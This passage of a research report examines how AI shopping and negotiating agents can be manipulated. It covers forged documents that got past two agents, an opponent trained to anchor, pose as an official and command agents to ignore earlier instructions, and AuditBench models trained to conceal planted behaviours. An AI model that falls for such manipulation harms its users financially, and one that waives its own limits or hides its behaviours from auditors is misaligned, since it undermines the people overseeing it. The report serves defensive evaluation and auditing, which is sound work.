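With a minimum margin of 50 percent, an item that cost $5 could not sell for less than $10. Seymour's rule set the same limit, but it was only a sentence in a message, and the agent that enforced it could also waive it. If the newsroom's checkout had enforced a minimum price, Claudius could not have cut its prices to zero, whatever documents it accepted. The limit would also have to cover refunds, store credits and gifts, or the losses would move there, as they did under Seymour. A separate cap on purchases could have kept Claudius from buying the PlayStation.

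A buying agent needs a maximum price instead. According to Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*, the card or token that an agent receives can carry limits on amount, currency and merchant. For now the user has to review each request, but Stripe plans to let people set their own spending limits. Meta has put a separate system, Sentinel, between Muse and the outside world. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Sentinel allows each action, blocks it or asks the user. A seller who has persuaded Muse must still get past Sentinel. But Seymour was also a second check, and the same forged papers got past both agents. A second system gives more protection if it follows fixed rules or has no contact with the persuader.

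Hard limits prevent large losses but not most small ones. In Project Deal, one participant's agent could spend up to $100 on a bicycle. The same broken folding bike cost $38 when Haiku was selling it and $65 when Opus was, and both prices were under the limit.

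## How complete the lists of biases are

Researchers usually test language models against a list of human biases compiled by psychologists, so they can miss a costly habit that isn't on the list.

### The lists in use

The longest list in common use is an online encyclopedia article with about 240 entries. Volunteers add the entries, and the evidence behind them varies widely. They range from anchoring to "plant blindness" (overlooking plants). In 2016, John Manoogian and Buster Benson turned an earlier version into a poster of 188 biases, the Cognitive Bias Codex.

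In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) ranked the Codex's 188 biases by the number of Google Scholar results for each bias together with words such as "decision" and "management". They took the top 30, then replaced three that they could not test on a language model and two that duplicated others. Their ranking reflects how often management researchers mention a bias, which may have little to do with how much money it costs.

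Later researchers used other criteria to choose which biases to study. Knipper and colleagues looked for biases that are common in important decisions. They left out any that other researchers had not reliably replicated, that were special cases of a broader bias, or that had causes irrelevant to language models. Huang and colleagues required that an experimenter be able to trigger the bias and compare the answer with a computable standard. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso modeled only biases with enough published evidence to estimate their strength.

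| List | Size | Basis for choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia article | About 240 | Volunteers' additions |
| Cognitive Bias Codex (2016) | 188 | Earlier version of the article |
| Malberg and colleagues (2024) | 30 | Mentions in management research |
| Itzhak and colleagues (2025) | 32 | Malberg's 30, plus two that tuning had made more apparent |
| Knipper and colleagues (2025) | 8 | Common, well replicated and relevant to models |
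| Huang and colleagues (2026) | 4 families with 11 categories | Can be triggered and scored |
| Affonso (2026) | 4 | Enough evidence to estimate a strength |

Several of these lists draw on earlier ones. Itzhak and colleagues reused all of Malberg's biases, and Huang and colleagues took their questions about judgment from Malberg's test set. Overlap between such studies is weak evidence that the biases they share are the ones that matter. Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models, now outdated, and found each of the 30 biases in at least some of them, so the 158 biases they left out probably include others that models have.

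### Overlapping and uneven entries

One behavior often has several names. If an agent tends to buy the first product in a list, researchers might call this position bias, order bias or a primacy effect. Huang and colleagues put the behavior in two of their families, information processing and response biases, but none of their 11 categories is named after order.

Separate entries can also have a common cause. Malberg's list includes loss aversion, status quo bias and the endowment effect (demanding more to give up an item than one would pay to get it). Economists often use loss aversion to explain the other two, so a strongly loss-averse model might fail all three tests and appear to have three weaknesses instead of one. Knipper and colleagues tried to avoid such overlap, but they list "prospect theory bias" alongside framing, which Kahneman and Tversky also used prospect theory to explain.

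Other entries cover too much. Malberg and colleagues cite a 1998 classification that divides framing effects into three types:

- Risky-choice framing describes the same gamble as a gain or a loss, as in Kahneman and Tversky's questions about $1,000 and $2,000.
- Attribute framing describes one feature positively or negatively. A shop can write that 95 percent of buyers kept a jacket or that 5 percent returned it.
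- Goal framing presents an action as a way to gain something or to avoid losing it. A hotel can offer $10 off for paying early or charge $10 extra for paying late.

Malberg and colleagues tested only attribute framing, while Chandramouli and Gernand tested only risky-choice framing. A model could pass one of these tests and fail the other, so a report that a model "resists framing" means little unless it names the type of framing. GPT-3.5 had trouble when prices were quoted as points per unit instead of units per point, which doesn't clearly fit any of the three types.

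The number of entries is a poor measure of how much a list covers, because some entries overlap and others combine several effects. For example, splitting framing into three entries would lengthen Malberg's list without adding any tests.

### Looking only for human mistakes

Malberg's and Knipper's selection rules could remove a human bias that made no sense for a model, but they could not add a bias that people lack. There is little reason to expect models and people to have the same biases. According to PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, people rely on mental shortcuts because their time and mental energy are limited, and models don't share these biological limits. Cherep and colleagues make the same point about their shopping agents, which still responded strongly to nudges. Models have other limits, such as the amount of text they can process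 at once, which may produce other errors.

Some human biases also translate poorly into tests for models. To test the illusion of control, Malberg and colleagues told a model that it had been hired to supervise an activity that succeeds 50 percent of the time. Some versions added that the model knew the activity very well or could run it freely. They counted any estimate of success above 50 percent as an illusion. But an experienced manager may well do better than average, so an answer of 60 percent could be sensible.

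Even when people and models share a bias, its strength in people can be a poor predictor of its strength in models. One field study that Affonso cites found that services with endorsement badges received 40.6 percent more orders from people. An increase of that size would raise a product's share of sales from 10 percent to about 14 percent. In the mock shop ACES, an "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's share from 10 percent to between 20 and 43 percent, depending on the model.

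### Biases without a human counterpart

Huang and colleagues describe one family of biases, response biases, as specific to language models and without a direct human counterpart. This family includes agreeing too readily, flattering the user and giving long answers. But people also agree with interviewers out of politeness, and the order of the answer options affects how they respond to surveys. These biases may have a different cause in models, but a list of human biases would have led a tester to look for them.

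The column preferences that Allouah and colleagues found in ACES are a better example. Position affects people's choices too, so a list of human biases would suggest testing for position effects. But it would not predict that GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash would each favor a different column of the same page, as they did. A seller can learn which column a model favors only by testing that model.

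Some models also seem to favor one of two arbitrary labels. In Zhang and colleagues' space game, Planet X and Planet Y gave rewards equally often when no adversary was involved, but GPT-3.5 visited Planet Y on 70 percent of its trips and Gemini 1.5 on 62 percent. The cause could be the letter or the order in which the instructions mentioned the planets. Swapping the letters in half of the runs would separate these explanations. The preference didn't reduce the models' rewards in this game because the planets were equally good. It would matter if a platform could assign the favored label to an inferior product and the model still chose it.

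Layout can have effects that are just as hard to predict from human psychology. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same investments more compactly, Llama 3.1 8B went from cautious to almost indifferent to risk. A list of human biases might include framing, but it would give a tester no reason to test the spacing of the text.

A preference for machine-written text is a weaker candidate. It is the first level of description effort in Affonso's model. But the ACES experiment with rewritten titles did not compare machine-written titles with equally informative human-written ones.

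### Violent texts and less healthy groceries

News of shopping agents that bought less healthy food after reading about violence traces back to an article in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, a journal in the Nature Portfolio. In it, Ben-Zion and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing State Anxiety in LLM Agents Reproduces Human-Like Biases in Consumer Decision-Making*, had ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fill grocery baskets in a simulated Walmart. SmarterArticles' *One Sad Paragraph* (2026) describes the design. Each model had a budget of $27, $54 or $108 and first read one of five stories, about a car accident, an ambush, a natural disaster, an assault or military combat. With 50 runs per combination, this made

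3 models × 3 budgets × 5 stories × 50 runs = 2,250 runs.

Another 450 runs used neutral texts. The researchers scored each basket's healthiness from 0 to 1 without telling the agents about the score. After a violent or distressing story, the score fell for all three models, by 0.105 on average. The drop was smallest after the assault (0.081) and largest after the ambush (0.126). Neutral texts changed the score by about 0.007.

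SmarterArticles emphasizes the effect sizes, which were 1.34 standard deviations for ChatGPT-5, 1.56 for Gemini and 2.02 for Claude. These are very large by the standards of psychology, but they don't mean that the baskets changed completely. If each model's score fell by about the average amount, the standard deviation was only about 0.05 to 0.08. Baskets from the same model would then have been very similar, so a moderate change would produce a large standardized effect.

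Whether this counts as a bias depends on the benchmark. The agents had to fill a basket within a budget, and a less healthy basket is not necessarily worse for every shopper. An easier benchmark to defend is that an unrelated story should not change the groceries at all. The agents did not meet it, unless they took the story as a clue about what the shopper had been through and might want to eat.

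This bias has a human counterpart. People under stress tend to choose more comfort food, so research on people predicted the direction of the effect. But Malberg's 30 biases, Knipper's eight and Huang's 11 categories all omit the effect of distressing text. The encyclopedia comes closest with the "hot-cold empathy gap", the tendency to underestimate how much hunger, fear or pain affects one's choices, but that is a different error. A tester who relied on any of these lists would have had no reason to run the grocery experiment.

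The effect may not extend to other decisions. Researchers who induced emotions in models playing the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game psychologists use to study risky choices, found no significant effect on average. It is also unclear who could profit from the grocery result. A snack company would have to get a distressing story into the text an agent reads before it shops, and Ben-Zion and colleagues did not put such stories on product pages. But a user could trigger the effect by accident. SmarterArticles describes an example from Ben-Zion and colleagues in which a person with post-traumatic stress disorder talks about the trauma with an AI companion that also buys the groceries.

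### The biases that Affonso left out

Affonso argues that real shopping agents have more weaknesses than the four in the simulation. Affonso lists two omitted biases in the main text, four in one supplementary note, and six in another, calling each of the six a further "attack surface". Most of the research cited for these six is not about shopping.

| Omitted bias | What the cited research studied | Relevance to a purchase |
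|---|---|---|
| Following the crowd | Models judging other models' answers | Indirect |
| Agreeing with the user | Assistants adapting to users' views | The user supplies the trigger, not the seller |
| Being deceived | Models' ability to deceive others | None shown |
| Moral biases | Models' views of right and wrong | None shown |
| Irrational reasoning | Classic psychology puzzles | Too general to count as a separate bias |
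| Favoring longer or more detailed text | Models judging other models' answers | Indirect |

The entry on deception has the weakest support, because the cited research does not establish that deception is a weakness. A model that can mislead others is not necessarily easy to mislead, and knowing how a trick works might even help it recognize one. Affonso is probably still right, since other evidence, such as the fake Christmas deal and the forged documents in the newsroom, shows that agents can fall for false claims.

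There is also better evidence on following the crowd, because Cherep and colleagues tested best-seller claims directly on shopping agents. The closest case of agreeing with the user is Anthropic's office shop, where employees talked the agent into discounts. The employees were customers, so in that case the other side of the deal did control what triggered the bias.

Moral biases remain a conjecture. Affonso suggests that sellers could appeal to a model's values in their descriptions. This would exploit a bias if the agent paid extra for moral language that carried no information, but a buyer who cares about fair wages may want the agent to respond to a true claim about them. The study of classic puzzles is also poor evidence of predictable weaknesses, because most of the models' wrong answers did not match known human mistakes.

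### Sorting by task or by axiom

Researchers can also sort biases by what triggers them, where they occur or which rule they break, instead of extending the lists. The encyclopedia article uses a classification that Dimara and colleagues proposed in 2020, which groups biases by six tasks: estimating, deciding, assessing hypotheses, explaining causes, recalling and reporting opinions. A shopping agent mostly estimates and decides, so a tester could start with those two tasks. But the top-row effect and the decoy effect both occur when an agent decides, and the classification doesn't show that different parties might exploit them.

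Sorting biases by the axiom they violate has the advantage of not depending on human psychology. A tester can check whether a model picks a dominated option, whether its preferences form a cycle, and whether an irrelevant change affects its choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests several families of models against core axioms of rational choice and finds that reasoning before answering reliably makes them more rational and brings them closer to maximizing expected value.

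Such tests could catch a preference for Planet Y or for the second column even if no one had named that bias. But the tester still has to think of changing the label or the column, and the tests would miss a consistent preference that harms the principal.

### Sorting by who controls the trigger

A third way to classify the biases is by who could exploit them. A platform arranges the page, a seller describes and prices a product, and a negotiator responds to the agent's offers. The table applies this classification to the main documented vulnerabilities. "Empty" means none of the experiments here tested the combination, though others may have.

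| Trigger | Platform | Seller | Negotiator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Favored rows and columns | Empty | Empty |
| Speed of reply | Empty | First proposal wins | Empty |
| First number | Empty | Crossed-out prices, mixed results | Extreme opening offers |
| Praise or authority | "Overall Pick" badges | "Best seller" lines, invented awards | Forged documents |
| Wording or layout | Layout that changes risk aversion | Rewritten titles | Dominant style |
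| Decoy | Questionnaires only | Questionnaires only | Empty |
| Rewards over time | Planet game | Empty | Selfish trustee in the trust game |
| Details that are hard to find | Extra costs | Package weights | Empty |
| Distressing text | Empty | Empty | Empty |

Eleven of the 27 cells are empty, and five of these are in the negotiator's column. Bargaining experiments have concentrated on opening offers. A negotiator could also add a decoy by offering a clearly worse contract next to the one it wants the agent to sign, or hide an expensive term deep in a long message.

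A filled cell can suggest what to test in an empty one. In Magentic Marketplace, agents usually accepted the first proposal they received, which rewards a seller for replying quickly. A platform that delivers the messages could exploit this habit by delaying some of them. In the earlier example of meals with random prices between $16 and $24, always delivering the most expensive of three offers first would raise the average price from $20 to $22 for an agent that takes the first offer. A platform that earns a commission on the price would have a reason to do this.

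Some empty cells in the table may matter little. For example, a seller usually cannot reorder a marketplace's results, though it can choose the order of sizes or versions on its own product page. The columns can also overlap. Walmart ranks products, sells many of them and runs its own shopping agent, so it could combine several triggers that the table separates.

The three columns also leave out the user and the deployer. The user chooses the language of the prompt and may tell the agent distressing stories, while the deployer writes the agent's standing instructions. Adding them would cover most of the parties that can normally influence a purchase.

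The rows are much harder to complete, because each describes a trigger that someone has already thought of. Allouah and colleagues randomized the whole page, so they could measure column preferences without guessing in advance which column a model would favor. But they would not have found an effect of the page's background color, for instance, unless they had varied that too.

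## Tests that would show whether documented vulnerabilities are a lower bound

The lists of biases have gaps, so agents probably have weaknesses that no published experiment has exposed. Some researchers conclude that the real problem must be larger than the documented one. Affonso, for example, argues that adding more biases to the model in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* would only have strengthened its results. A documented vulnerability is a bias that a published test has shown to change a model's economic choices to someone's possible gain. Calling these vulnerabilities a lower bound could mean any of three things:

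- More kinds of bias: models have kinds of bias that nobody has documented.
- A larger worst case: someone could make a given model lose more than the largest loss anyone has measured.
- More harm in the market: people who use agents lose more in total than current estimates suggest.

### What follows from the definition

For a single model, the claim about the worst case is true by definition, at least in a weak form. Exploitability, E(m), is the worst loss, L(m, a), that any permitted move a can cause. If researchers have tried the moves a₁ to aₖ, then

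max L(m, aᵢ) ≤ E(m).

The documented loss may already equal the largest possible loss, because someone may have found the most damaging move. It is also a lower bound only for the model tested and the moves available in that test. A loss measured on GPT-4o sets no lower bound for GPT-5.6, and a loss caused by a platform sets no lower bound on what a seller with fewer moves could cause.

Measured losses also contain random error, so the largest of many measurements tends to overstate the true loss. Suppose researchers try 20 attacks that each really cost the buyer $1 on average, and each measurement has a standard error of 50 cents. The largest of the 20 measured losses will typically be about $1.93. To get a trustworthy lower bound, the researchers have to repeat the winning attack on new purchases and report only the new result.

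Finding new kinds of bias would not necessarily raise the worst-case loss, since each could cost less than the known ones. The worst-case loss can also turn out larger for other reasons, for example if a seller finds a much stronger version of a known trick.

Even if both of these claims are true, the market may lose less than current estimates. Suppose agents in a market make a million purchases a year. An analyst estimates that a sales trick affects 5 percent of these purchases and costs the buyer $4 each time, for a total of $200,000. Researchers then discover a new kind of bias that can cost a buyer $50, more than any documented loss. If exploiting it affects only 100 purchases a year, it adds $5,000. If the old trick affects 2 percent of purchases instead of 5, the total is $85,000, less than half the estimate. Harm can even fall as a model gains biases, as it sometimes did in Affonso's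 simulation.

### Known attacks against an open search

The most direct test of the worst case is a contest between two attackers. One may use only tricks from a published list, such as anchoring or best-seller claims, but can tune their details. The other may use any permitted move and learns by trial and error which ones work. Both get the same number of practice purchases and the same computing power, because an attacker with more attempts would probably find a more damaging trick whatever its method. Both are then tested against the agent on products and prices that neither has seen, so that a quirk of the practice tasks doesn't decide the result.

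Tests should measure the money lost, because similar success rates can hide large differences in it. *A Cue's Hidden Price* paired two otherwise matched products, added a line of sales text to one, and raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. Six kinds of line won at least 95 percent of choices at equal prices, but the price increases they could offset ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent. A scarcity notice won more choices at equal prices than a line saying that 9 out of 10 buyers keep one product and 1 out of 10 returns the other, but it offset a smaller price increase. A few lines still won more than half of the choices at 26 percent, the highest increase tested, so the study gives only a lower bound on the increase they can offset.

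Researchers would have to repeat the contest for each model. The strongest claims of popularity swayed Jev, a model that returns a probability of choosing each product instead of writing text, but most of these sales lines did not. None of the text models in the study showed the same pattern.

If the open search clearly beat the listed attacks on unseen tasks, that would show that the listed attacks understate the worst case. If the listed attacks did just as well even when both sides had much larger budgets, that would count against the claim, though a better search method could still overturn the result. The contest would support the claim about new kinds of bias only if the winning attacks worked in a way the list does not cover. Whoever judges this should not know which attacker produced which attack.

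A search found no published study that had run this contest. The closest was *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026), which had GPT-5.2 play four bargaining and bidding games against six models, including a copy of itself. An automatic search rewrote GPT-5.2's instructions over five rounds and kept the four most profitable versions each time. In one game, the players divide 100 units and each has costs of 30, so a deal leaves 40 units of profit to share. If they make no deal, both get zero. The table shows average profits over 20 games.

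| Target model | Untrained opponent's profit | Trained opponent's profit | Target's profit against trained opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 |

All six models lost money on average, although they could have avoided any loss by refusing to deal. GPT-5.2 gave its opponent the smallest profit, but only because it sometimes refused. Its average and its opponent's add up to 26 units, and they would add up to 40 if it had dealt in every game, so it made a deal in 13 of the 20 games. It lost about 20 units per deal.

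Testing with an untrained opponent therefore greatly understates what a trained one can take. But the untrained opponent did not use a list of known attacks, so the experiment cannot show how much a good list would have missed. Wang and colleagues also tested the attacks on the same games, with the same costs, that were used in the search.

The attacks look mostly familiar. The opponent learned to anchor, create urgency, ask for the other side's limit and pose as an official. Wang and colleagues write that the opponent did not mainly rely on prompt injection, but about half of the 21 groups of messages in their appendix involve false authority or commands to ignore earlier instructions. Part of the loss therefore comes from lies about the rules of the game, and a fixed minimum share in the software would have prevented that part. Repeating the search while allowing only truthful messages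 would show how much of the loss comes from biases.

*EvoEmo* (2025) also provides some evidence against there being many undiscovered kinds of bias. It evolved the emotional tactics of agents in price negotiations, and reports that the tactics that emerged were the ones that target the buyer's cognitive biases. However, a search over emotional tactics was unlikely to find a bias such as a preference for the second column of a page.

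### Searching again without the known triggers

Researchers could test whether models have kinds of bias missing from the lists by removing the known triggers and letting an attacker search again. They would delete all badges and put every description into a short feature table with the same format. They would also show the agent the products in several random orders and take its most frequent choice. A new attacker would train against this protected agent with the same budget as before. If large losses remained, that would mean the agent has weaknesses the known triggers do not explain. If losses fell close to zero and stayed there through several rounds of fixing and searching, the lists would cover most of what an attacker can exploit with the permitted moves.

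A fall in losses is hard to interpret, though, because each safeguard also limits what the attacker can do. Standard descriptions, for example, block both known and undiscovered effects of wording. Researchers should therefore add the safeguards one at a time and leave sellers other ways to influence the agent, such as prices, photographs, package sizes and the timing of offers. They would also need to check what the protected agent buys from honest sellers, because hiding a genuine award or a useful description could cost the buyer more than the bias did.

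Li and colleagues did something similar but left out the second search. They read the records of 200 shopping sessions and found that the agents stopped looking too early, ranked the user's preferences in an order the user had not stated, and bought before establishing facts such as the full price. Their program for correcting these weaknesses raised GPT-5.6-Sol's success in the large store to 80 percent (12 of 15 attempts), close to the 90 percent it managed without sales tactics. The model succeeded in only 13 percent of attempts when it received much the same guidance as written advice, and in 67 percent when it used only the program's checking step.

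Most of the damage in that store therefore seems to come from weaknesses the researchers had already identified. But the store used the same tactics throughout, so nobody knows how much damage a platform could do if it adapted its tactics to the program.

One of these weaknesses also shows how hard it is to decide whether a bias is new. Users asked for a product with two qualities, such as a light laptop with a long battery life, without saying which mattered more. Among the products it had looked at, GPT-5.6-Sol usually bought the one that was best on the quality mentioned first, in 45 of 50 sessions with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. This could be a new bias or another case of overweighting whatever comes first.

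Wang and colleagues also repaired their models by having each one summarize its worst defeats as a short list of rules, which they then added to its instructions. All six models then made a profit of 1.6 to 9.3 units against the same opponent in the 100-unit game. Wang and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that the repaired models also held up against newly trained opponents in most settings, though a minority of cases needed more rounds of repair. They give no figures. Such figures would be the closest thing so far to a result for this test.

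### Planting biases for auditors to find

Researchers can also measure how much an audit misses by training known biases into a model and counting how many the auditors find. Buchanan and Foster have trained different levels of risk aversion into copies of a small Llama model, so planting economic preferences is feasible. Some planted biases should be odd, such as a preference for product codes ending in 7, because auditors already know to look for familiar ones like anchoring. The test should also include models with no planted bias, to measure how often auditors report something that isn't there.

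Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audit finds 12 of 20 planted biases, or 60 percent, and also finds 12 kinds of bias that the model had from the start. If natural biases are as easy to find as planted ones, the model started with about 12/0.6 = 20 kinds, and about eight are still unknown. The estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted biases, the audit's true success rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 percent, which puts the total between about 15 and 33.

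If an audit found few of the planted biases, that would be only indirect evidence that models have undocumented kinds of bias, because it would show that audits can miss many biases. An audit that found nearly all the planted biases, but no natural ones beyond those already published, would be evidence against undocumented kinds.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran this kind of test on behaviors unrelated to shopping. They planted one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to admit it. An AI investigator then tried to identify each model's planted behavior. Its success depended heavily on the training method. Models trained on artificial documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations, and better training in concealment made the task harder still.

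An audit's success rate therefore applies only to biases that researchers planted in the same way, and nobody knows which planting method best imitates biases from ordinary training. Shopping biases may be easier to find in one respect, because developers have no obvious reason to train a model to conceal them.

### Estimating how many kinds remain unseen

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the species in a forest, because their samples miss some. They use the number of species seen only once or twice to estimate how many they missed. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies the same statistics to software testing, with test inputs in place of animals and kinds of program behavior in place of species. Researchers could do the same with successful attacks on an agent.

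The basic estimate comes from Alan Turing, who developed it while breaking the Enigma code, and his colleague I. J. Good. If n attacks have succeeded and f₁ kinds of attack have occurred exactly once, the probability that the next successful attack will be of a new kind is about

f₁/n.

In an invented example, 40 successful attacks fall into 12 kinds, of which five occurred once and three occurred twice. The estimated probability that the next successful attack is of a new kind is 5/40, or 12.5 percent, because if we remove each attack in turn, its kind is missing from the other 39 in five of the 40 cases.

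The statistician Anne Chao's formula estimates the total number of kinds. If S is the number of kinds seen so far and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice, the total is at least about

S + f₁²/(2f₂) = 12 + 25/6 ≈ 16.

So at least four or so kinds are probably still missing. The formula comes from a standard inequality. If kind i turns up λᵢ times on average in a search of this size, the expected numbers of kinds seen zero, one and two times are

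f₀ = Σ e^(−λᵢ), f₁ = Σ λᵢe^(−λᵢ), f₂ = ½ Σ λᵢ²e^(−λᵢ).

The number of unseen kinds, f₀, is at least f₁²/(2f₂), because f₁² is at most f₀ × 2f₂ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. f₀ equals this bound when all kinds are equally common and exceeds it when some are much rarer than others.

Both estimates assume that the attacks are independent draws from a source that does not change. A trained attacker violates this assumption because it repeats what worked before. Researchers could instead run 40 separate searches from different starting points and count one attack from each. The estimates also cover only attacks that the search method can produce. Research cited in *A Cue's Hidden Price* found that edits to images can steer models' choices, and a search that varies only text would miss these attacks. The estimates also don't measure financial losses, so the undiscovered kinds of attack could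 be very costly or almost harmless.

The result also depends on how people sort the attacks into kinds. If two of the five kinds seen once are versions of common kinds, only 10 kinds remain, with three seen once and three seen twice. The probability of a new kind then drops to 7.5 percent, and the estimated total number of kinds drops to 11.5.

The groups in Wang and colleagues' appendix would not suit such a count. A program sorted each game's messages separately by wording, into a number of groups set in advance. Posing as an authority appears in groups from all four games. For a meaningful count, researchers would have to write the sorting rules before the search and have several people apply them independently.

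### What a clean record can show

An agent that never fails in a test may still fail later. If it fails with probability p on each purchase, the chance of no failures in n independent purchases is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so a test with no failures makes failure rates above 3/n unlikely but does not rule out lower ones.

Claude Opus, for example, never bought the fake deal in the Christmas-shopping trial. If it made a ninth of the purchases, or 684, its true failure rate could be as high as 3/684, or 0.44 percent. At that rate, it would buy the fake deal about 4,400 times in a million purchases.

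*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes a related limit. If testers have never seen a costly error, any such error must belong to a kind of behavior they have not seen. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance of seeing any new behavior is therefore also an upper limit on the chance of a costly error. If testers sorted the 684 purchases by how the agent had reached its decision, and seven patterns occurred only once, the limit would be 7/684, or about 1 percent.

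These limits apply to purchases like the ones in the test and are weak evidence about the worst case. Suppose one wording in 1,000 fools an agent every time. A tester who tries 684 random wordings has about an even chance of missing it, but once a seller finds it, they can use it on every customer. A test that finds no failures is much stronger evidence if the attacker was learning from each attempt.

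### Running the market simulation with real models

To test the claim about market harm, researchers could repeat Affonso's simulation with language models as the shoppers, keeping the six sellers and the platform and letting both learn. They should make bidding cheap enough for sellers to profit from it, and measure buyers' losses against the best available product. Losses above the formula's $11.20 per purchase would suggest that this estimate is too low, and smaller losses that it is too high.

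Affonso's four main conditions add up to 8 million purchases, which would take too much computing with real models, but a smaller version may be feasible. The extra harm from joint learning appeared within about 3,500 rounds on average, so running each condition ten times at that length would take 140,000 purchases. *A Cue's Hidden Price* already used a similar number of trials (113,472).

Sellers in such a test would not have to look for biases deliberately. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), market selection determined which agents' instructions survived, and the instructions evolved towards undesirable behavior even though nobody had given the process an objective and the agents did not know they were under selection. Profitable tricks could spread through a real market in the same way.

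No published study seems to have run the full test. Huang and Xiao's car-rental market counts against the claim, because prices changed much less with real models than with simple rules, but no platform ranked the products. Li and colleagues tested real models as shoppers in nine marketplaces. Five families of models bought the best product in 78.6 percent of runs on neutral sites and 17.3 percent on sites with sales tactics. This effect is much larger, but the platforms did not learn, and a count of wrong purchases does not measure how much money the buyers lost.

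Even a full rerun would measure the harm in only one artificial market. To estimate the harm in real markets, researchers would also need to know how often agents encounter each tactic, which models people use, and how many bad purchases users reject before paying. Platforms and the companies that run the agents have much of this data, but outside researchers generally do not.

### Why the documented losses may be too high

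Newer models resist many of the documented tactics better. In Li and colleagues' general store, with only brief reasoning, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 bought the best product at or near zero percent of the time against all eight tactics, while GPT-5.5 bought it 11.7 percent of the time and GPT-5.6-Sol 51.7 percent. More reasoning raised GPT-5.5's rate to about 50 percent. A large loss measured on GPT-4o is therefore weak evidence of what a buyer using a current model would lose.

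Updates can also make a bias stronger. For example, the official release of Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the top row more than the preview had. Findings about a version go out of date when people stop using it, so researchers would have to rerun the tests on each major release to keep their figures current.

Publication bias could make models look more vulnerable than they are, because researchers and journals have more reason to publish a striking bias than a null result. Suppose 20 teams each test a different harmless detail, such as the background color of a page, and each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one team finds an effect is 64 percent, and readers may see only that result. False alarms would also inflate the Good–Turing and Chao estimates, since an effect that arose by chance is likely to appear only once and look like a rare bias. Researchers should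 repeat any attack that worked only once before counting it.

Secrecy makes the public record understate vulnerabilities, because a seller who discovers a profitable trick has good reason not to publish it. Registering tests in advance and publishing every result would reduce false alarms, but it would not reveal what sellers keep to themselves.

Laboratory attackers also have powers that most sellers lack. The adversary in Zhang and colleagues' planet game decided whether each visit paid. Li and colleagues switched on all eight tactics at once, and describe this as a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents fail on real sites. Wang and colleagues' opponent could lie without consequences, whereas a real seller who lies risks bad reviews, a closed account or a lawsuit. The opponent could also practice on the same game repeatedly.

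Large platforms face fewer of these limits and could test far more than the 60 or so sets of instructions that Wang and colleagues tried. Researchers could therefore report losses separately for a small seller who writes honest descriptions, a seller willing to lie, and a platform that controls the whole page.
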